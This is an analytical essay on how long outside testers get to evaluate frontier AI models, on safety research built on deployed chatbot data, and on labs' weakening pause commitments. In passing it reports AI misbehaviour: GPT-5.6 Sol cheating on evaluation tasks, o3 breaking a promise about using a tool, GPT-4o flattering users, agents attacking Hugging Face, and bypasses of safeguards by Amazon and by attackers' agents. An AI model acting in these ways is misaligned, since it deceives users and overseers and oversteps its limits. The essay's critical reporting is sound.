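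With enough chips, a lab can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Long tasks are slower to test, because people have to read the model's failed attempts and work out whether the model or the test was at fault. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, it found seven faulty tasks. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a task would take a person. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised its estimate for this model from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

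Trials that compare people working with and without a model are slower still, because the lab has to recruit participants and wait for them to finish. Retraining after a bad result adds an unpredictable delay.

### How long testers have had

The table combines press reports with miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from system cards and testers' reports, and miclchen then spot-checked the entries. Many releases are missing because nobody published how long their testing took.

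| Release | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About six months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour | About ten weeks before launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
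| OpenAI models in the *Financial Times* report, April 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, for some testers |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
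| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not published |

Testing periods shortened most after GPT-4. From September 2024 on, they ranged from a few days to about three weeks, with no clear trend. The case that testing became much shorter therefore depends heavily on GPT-4, which was unusual because OpenAI began recruiting its testers in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before anyone was racing to match it.

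US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported on OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o. Three people told the newspaper that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date chosen by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A member of the preparedness team said that one week was enough to finish the tests but that the schedule had been "squeezed", and that the team had resolved not to do it again. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

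The same team member gave some details that count in OpenAI's favour. His team rehearsed for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities and agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found something alarming. A bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched, but probably not the launch date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a wider reduction in OpenAI's safety testing, citing eight people familiar with it. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised it as a cut from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

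That comparison sets the longest testing period for one model against the shortest for another. METR tested o3 and o4-mini, which came out five days after the article, for two or three weeks, still far less than six months.

### Whether automation explains the difference

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had shortened its testing schedule by making the tests more efficient, partly through automation. This explanation is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and mark. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks within two weeks, allowing the model up to 32 million tokens (fragments of words) for each attempt.

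Automation can't account for testing time falling from six months to one week, though. Even if automated tests took no time to run, they would have had to replace about 96% of the original schedule. Experts did most of GPT-4's outside testing by hand, and one tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work.

Hiring more testers can partly make up for a shorter testing period. A hundred experts working for one week put in as many hours as ten experts working for ten weeks. But the hundred can't build on each other's discoveries as much, and an expert who thinks of a better way to draw out a dangerous skill in the second week will be too late to try it.

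The testers' own statements are the best check on OpenAI's explanation, and they mostly go against it. METR had six days with o1-preview and wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do, although such a test is meant to set that bound. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR also tested o3 in a relatively short time and expected more effort to produce higher scores. Automation speeds up existing tests, but people still need to develop new ones for models with new abilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

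More time doesn't solve every problem either. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It estimated that the model could complete tasks 11.3 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks over 270 hours long if cheating counted as success. METR (2026) regarded neither estimate as reliable. Another month with the same tasks would probably not have helped much. METR based its judgement that the model was not dangerously far ahead partly on other test results that OpenAI supplied.

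### Which version the testers had, and how much they could see

A lab that wants results before launch has to give testers an unfinished model. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and the UK institute got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later training can make a model more capable or change its behaviour, so the results may not hold for the released version. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were basically identical to the released models, but outsiders could not check this.

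Testing only the final version would avoid this problem, but it would either leave less time for testing or delay the launch. The safest approach is to start on early checkpoints and repeat the most important tests on the last one. OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. It wrote that outside assessors of o3 had access to both early checkpoints and the final candidates, although METR's published work covered earlier checkpoints. In 2026, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

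Outside testers' access has also become deeper. The groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for weeks could only send it requests and read its answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and it received a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and information about incidents inside OpenAI. A week of testing with access to a model's reasoning may well be more useful than a month without it. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that increased access and better methods had made its evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful than earlier ones.

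Testers still depend on the lab's cooperation and honesty. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had assumed these statements were true and had not verified them. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review did not change the evaluation's conclusions or tone, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

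### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three labs released important models without reporting their tests on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

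A lab may finish its tests before it finishes the card, so a late card doesn't prove that the lab tested late. But customers used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for weeks while outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had checked for serious dangers. OpenAI omitted GPT-4.1's card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. That reason has some merit, since a weaker model is less likely to have new dangerous abilities, but it would be more convincing if someone other than the seller decided which models count as frontier models.

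Reporting by the leading labs was better in 2026, at least for their main models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 both gave details of outside testing. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol appeared on the day OpenAI announced the model. The Future of Life Institute still found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations that July, including a lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research.

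The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves less room for delay. Signatories must submit a safety report before release, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires them to have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most types of serious risk and most testing methods. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of that minimum.

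### Longer cards and more tests

System cards have become much longer. Anthropic's card was about 40 pages for the Claude 3 models in March 2024 and about 120 for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The cards also cover a wider range of tests. OpenAI's card for o3 reported results on harmful requests, invented facts, bias and attempts to get around the safeguards, along with work by METR on autonomy, Apollo on deception and Pattern Labs on cyberattacks. It included unflattering results, such as Apollo's finding that o3 promised a user not to use a certain tool and then used it.

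Page counts exaggerate the improvement, because some of the tests provide little information. On OpenAI's standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests, o3 scored at least 98% in every category, and o1 had done about as well. A test that nearly every model passes can't show whether the next one is safer. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic criticised tests based on single prompts and refusal rates, because a model may respond well at first and give harmful help later in a conversation. An update to GPT-4o also did well in OpenAI's routine tests, but the company withdrew it in April 2025 because it flattered users.

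Testing by government institutes is a clearer gain, since neither the British nor the American institute existed when GPT-4 came out. Both tested o3's cyber and biological capabilities, and the British institute also examined an early version of the model's safeguards. Government testers may have access to classified knowledge about weapons that a company lacks, and they don't profit from the launch. However, the American institute had only one week to test Claude Opus 4.6.

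In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer it their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", though he disliked letting the government pick the customers. OpenAI also said this degree of government control shouldn't become permanent.

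Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that testing before release can miss ways around a model's safeguards. Three days after the model launched on 9 June 2026, the US government banned foreigners from using it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards and use Fable to search for security weaknesses. Anthropic said the method was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did, but it built a system to detect and block such attempts before restoring access on 1 July. Either a longer test or a better-designed one of the same length might have found the gap.

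### Why testing got shorter

Competition is the best explanation for GPT-4o's rushed safety testing. OpenAI's leaders set the launch date before the catastrophic-risk tests began, and the launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI hasn't said that it chose the date for that reason. Still, the case closely fits the racing argument, because a rival was about to make announcements and the safety team had to fit its tests into the time left before launch.

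More frequent releases explain part of the general pattern. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and repeating six months of tests for a small upgrade would waste testers' time. Suppose a lab used to release one model a year after 24 weeks of testing and now releases eight, with three weeks of testing each. It still spends 24 weeks a year on testing, and each model differs less from the previous one. However, these small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested thoroughly.

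Frequent releases are partly a result of competition, so this explanation doesn't rule out commerce as a cause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. In September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the release cycle had become too fast. Better tools let labs run more tests in a week, but they don't explain why Apollo ran out of time.

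The time between the end of testing and the launch may matter more than the length of the tests. METR finished evaluating o1-preview on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI released it on 12 September. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and finished four days before its launch. Three or four days are enough to cancel a launch or adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. Labs now learn more about their models before release than they did in 2023, but they often get outside testers' results too late to change much without delaying the release.

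Release is also becoming the wrong deadline for safety testing. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a lab's own staff may use a powerful model for weeks before customers do. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legally required testing period of perhaps 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before a company may use a new model internally. A fixed period would protect testers from the pressure of launch dates, and it would apply to rivals as well. Its length would be somewhat arbitrary, though, and a lab could let the days pass without testing much.

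OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, but *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company named no partner and set no terms. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the new requirements slow down releases. OpenAI had strengthened them after the Hugging Face attack, while its rivals were still close behind. This fits the prediction that labs learn from incidents better than it fits the prediction that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI has not published how long the new reviews take.

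## Research that uses data from deployed products

Testing before release can miss faults that only appear once millions of people use a model. Only a small share of company papers study deployed systems, but several are detailed enough to test whether companies learn things about safety from their products that they could not learn from laboratory research, and whether they act on what they learn.

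### How Clio summarises conversations

A company with a popular chatbot has far more conversations than its staff could read, and many of them are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a tool that uses AI models to read the conversations. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Clio converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close together. Another model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few people or conversations, then removes summaries that still contain private information. An analyst can see, for example, that about 10% of conversations concern web and mobile apps, but can't see what anyone wrote.

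Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that Clio's privacy protections are still too weak to prevent leaks.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the last privacy check, links results to accounts, and lets a few authorised staff read suspicious conversations. For example, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts set up to produce spam, which Anthropic banned. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, staff used Clio to look for problems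 they hadn't thought to test for, and adjusted their safeguards.

Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety filters. The filters flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and for statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A laboratory tester could easily write a request about a CV, but would think to test it only if she suspected that a safety filter might flag it.

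Much of this is product safety work, such as banning spammers, which doesn't teach other researchers much. Some of it also improves the product. The blogger Willison quotes an explanation of how Anthropic used topics identified by Clio to commission new training data so that Claude would refuse fewer reasonable requests. But Clio's published method is also a contribution to research. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the obstacle for other researchers is access to conversations rather than money.

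### What 1.5 million conversations showed

The most ambitious safety study built on Clio is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). (Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic the month after the paper came out.) The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to see how often a chatbot might disempower the people using it. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

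A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to it. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe.

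| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 | About 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | About 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | About 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | About 270 |

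In some of these conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then later told Claude they regretted it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

At these rates, a researcher with 1,000 transcripts would have a 47% chance of finding no severe case of reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues had over a thousand cases, enough to compare them and see that Claude more often went along with a user's existing belief than invented a falsehood.

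The rates are not precise, though. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-step scale. Small errors also matter a lot when cases are rare. If the model had wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations as severe, that would account for 750 of the 1,140 cases. The figures for actual harm are more likely too low than too high, because the study looked at each conversation separately and would miss anyone who later regretted Claude's advice but didn't tell Claude. The results also cover only Claude's consumer users, who may differ from ChatGPT's.

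Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The potential for disempowerment increased over that period. They couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, people had become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people were leaving ratings. It isn't clear whether the study led to any change in Claude.

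The paper found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is its most worrying result for a commercial lab because training a model to earn good ratings could make the problem worse.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI had run into a similar problem in April 2025, while preparing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually frank account of it.

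The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chatted with it before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions outweighed the good results, and it went ahead with the launch.

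OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, it praised hunger to someone pretending to have an eating disorder. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

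The case supports both sides. Users' ratings helped cause the flattery, and good results from the small trial then helped persuade OpenAI to release the update, much as critics of commercialization would expect. But a few days of wide use exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company withdrew the update, began adding tests for flattery to its launch process, and promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when other metrics looked good.

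OpenAI learned more from deployment about the gaps in its own process than about the underlying danger of flattery. Research published in 2023 had already shown that human feedback can encourage flattery, and the 2024 *Safetywashing* comparison included a benchmark for it. OpenAI could have run a similar test before launch. The test might have missed this particular version, but the company didn't need millions of users to learn that it should test for flattery.

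### People in distress

OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the episode was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who might be in serious distress. The following numbers apply those percentages to the more than 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

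| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | About 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | About 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added to get a total. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on such low rates.

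These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have got useful help. To judge safety, one would need to know how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI retrained the model after working with more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that undesirable answers in real use then fell by 65% in conversations about suicide and severe mental illness, and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance.

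However, OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that ChatGPT had given one bad answer each to 10% of the 1.2 million people showing suicidal intent each week. A 65% cut would then reduce bad answers from 120,000 to 42,000 a week, but with a starting rate of 1%, the cut would be from 12,000 to 4,200. OpenAI also set its own definition of a bad answer. As a partial check, clinicians rated answers in difficult test conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

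Even so, this is the best of these examples of product data making a product safer. OpenAI used real conversations to find where risks arose, changed the model and measured the result in real use. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

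### Reports on criminals and spies

Laboratory research is weakest on misuse, because a tester can show that a model is able to write ransomware but not who will ask it to. Anthropic published reports on real misuse in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), described a large extortion operation that used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. It also described North Koreans who used Claude to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

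Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage set up AI agents to check whether security software had detected its malware and to keep rewriting the code until it escaped detection. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Other attackers broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

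The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) described the cyberattacks as cheaper rather than new. This still matters because Anthropic reported that lone criminals were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. WDBO (2026) highlighted attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

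Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is. Almost none of them involved its most powerful models, which may be because the safeguards on those models work well or because their misuse is harder to detect.

In a more systematic study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI systems to work for them rather than for their technical skill. Anthropic updated its detection tools accordingly. The study counts as safety research even though it grew out of enforcement, because other companies can use the finding.

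It is partly true that Anthropic learned about these attacks only because it had sold the attackers a useful tool. But many of the attackers could instead have used freely downloadable models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, and then no company could have watched them or closed their accounts.

### Whether users are test subjects

The New Republic objects that Anthropic treats ordinary customers as test subjects in a huge public health experiment. Anthropic concedes in its share filing that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour are "not yet fully understood", and that the risks may be particularly acute for children.

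The GPT-4o case supports this objection. People who join a medical trial know they are in one, but OpenAI's users had no warning that their chatbot might behave differently. The company didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later said it would sometimes let people volunteer to try a new version first.

Defenders can answer that some effects of any popular technology become visible only when many people use it, and that most users get something valuable in return. This supports watching a product closely after release, but it is a poor reason to release an update to everyone when some testers have doubts.

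Studies of volunteers can also answer some of these questions. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on the psychological and social effects of chatbots. Such a trial can separate a chatbot's effects from people's existing problems, which OpenAI's weekly percentages can't do, but it is much less useful for studying rare problems. In a week-long trial of 1,000 typical ChatGPT users, one or two would be expected to show signs of suicidal planning.

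### Who can check the results

Companies also decide which findings to release, and Strauss and colleagues argue that unflattering ones could hurt sales. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge in the Clio paper that competition discourages companies from sharing data on how people use their products, even when sharing would benefit the public. The researcher Anka Reuel says in Situational Intelligence's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026) that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what companies publish.

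Anthropic tried to meet this objection in spring 2026. *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes how the company let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies and run them through Clio on roughly 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude. This data on real use corrected the impression, left by earlier research, that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

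The researchers are allowed to publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic, which can review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that would help people misuse Claude. But the researchers never saw the conversations, only Clio's categories and percentages. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic also manually reviewed every summary before sharing it. It withheld or altered less than 5% of the categories in each study, and told the researchers which ones and why.

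Outsiders can now ask their own questions, which is an improvement, but they still depend on Anthropic's tool and the company's honesty. None of the three groups set out to measure how often Claude does serious harm, and nobody has independently repeated Sharma and colleagues' study or recalculated OpenAI's figures.

### Failures too rare to find

Ordinary use may also reveal little about the worst dangers. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If one conversation in 10 million led to a disaster, a random sample of 1.5 million would have an 86% chance of containing no such conversation.

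Checking every conversation would be of limited help because so few are dangerous. Out of 100 million conversations a day, about 10 would be, and a filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Investigators can sometimes do better by following up on suspicious accounts, which may be how they catch rare cases such as the biological research. But that works only if the danger comes from a user. Customer chats would not show the problem if a model behaved well with customers but badly when it had more freedom. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, not while serving customers.

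### What would have been possible without a mass product

The claim that products yield knowledge unavailable elsewhere is true of some of these findings and false of others.

| Finding | Did it need a mass product? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings can encourage flattery | No | Researchers knew this before the GPT-4o update |
| A typical model used to score answers in training doesn't reliably discourage disempowering ones | No | Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts |
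| Safety filters block harmless requests | Partly | Testers can write examples, but have to think of them first |
| About 1 in 700 weekly users shows signs of suicidal planning | Yes | Such a low rate requires a very large number of real users |
| Networks of accounts coordinate abuse | Yes | It takes real accounts and people with something to gain |

Products were most valuable for measuring how common a problem is and for seeing the ways determined people use a model. They were less necessary for discovering why models misbehave.

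Public collections of chats can fill part of the gap. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about a million conversations, so at the rate found for Claude it would contain about 760 severe cases of reality distortion, which is enough to study. But its users more often set out to test a model's limits, and another collection, WildChat, leans towards casual and creative use. The outside researchers practised their questions on WildChat, and some that worked well there gave misleading results with Claude's users.

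These studies required a large number of ordinary users, but not a profit. ChatGPT began as a free research preview, and a donor-funded lab could have run a chatbot for research. It could hardly have afforded to serve 800 million people a week, but it would have needed far fewer. A tenth of Sharma and colleagues' sample would still have contained over 100 severe cases of reality distortion.

The published research also covers business customers least, although they matter most commercially and pay for much of Claude's development. The Clio paper's results, Sharma and colleagues' study and the outside researchers' pilot all cover consumers, while two business clients bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic. Anthropic searches some business traffic for abuse, but little published research examines how Claude affects the employees who work with it at those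 companies.

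## Safety commitments and pauses under competition

If a lab learns from its tests or its users that a model is dangerous but sells it anyway, the finding protects nobody. Acting on such a finding usually delays the lab's work or costs it money, so the delays and losses a lab accepts are good evidence of how much influence its safety researchers have. Written commitments are weaker evidence because a lab gives up nothing until it has to keep them, but they let outsiders know in advance which findings should stop a release.

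### Exceptions for what rivals do

The labs' main commitments are in their frontier safety frameworks, which tie levels of model capability to required safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

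The case for this exception is that a safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But the exception may let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose OpenAI has a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its own to 70% and still be the more careful of the two. It would have to decide that this added little to the overall risk, but it would make that judgement itself. OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the exception so far, and it promised to say so if it did.

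Anthropic made a bigger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports the company's view that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible unless the whole industry acts together.

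The race model gives that view some support, because in it a careful team that slows down alone may let a less careful one win. Critics suspect a financial motive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic, points out that the company removed the pledge in the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change.

A better objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a lab is then most tempted to carry on. A lab with a big lead risks little by pausing and could do so without a pledge. And since no lab has held the lead for long, Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead to pause under the new policy.

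### Goals instead of a pledge

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular Risk Reports, and outside review of those reports in certain cases. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says public deadlines should help its departments work together. It believes the older policy did this when the company built protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. If so, written commitments have already changed what Anthropic does, and the deadlines could be useful even though nobody can enforce them.

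By October 2026 the results were mixed. Anthropic met one goal early by building an automated system that attacks the company's safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic compared the system with people who had competed for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filter. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations, and it took a day or two, while the competitions had taken weeks to months. This is a substantial research result, though Anthropic has not yet published the details.

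It postponed another goal, a trial of extreme security measures, from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. In October it said it had broadly achieved the goal, although it hadn't focused on the physical security that would go with such measures.

Anthropic also retired its alignment goal, which was about making sure its models follow the written principles it trains them on. It had tested its arguments about alignment on model organisms, but less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Five dated goals remained, none of them mainly about alignment. One of them, to monitor all important AI development inside the company, could still help catch a misbehaving model.

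Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this record, including an archive of its old goals. But missing a roadmap date has no consequence for any model, whereas the old pledge would have stopped development if Anthropic had kept it.

### METR's review of a risk report

The Risk Reports are closer to release decisions, because Anthropic uses them to argue that the danger from its models is acceptably low. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the section containing this argument and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

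Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model lacked dangerous abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey.

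- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who put it at 0.1%.
- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent follow-up messages to people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the result, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.
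- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

METR also objected to the argument itself, saying it isn't enough to show that a model can't automate everything. A model that did all the engineering and experiments could speed up AI research enormously even if people still chose the direction.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. This is more reassuring about Opus 4.6 than about Anthropic's procedure, because nobody has months of evidence from public use when deciding whether to release a model.

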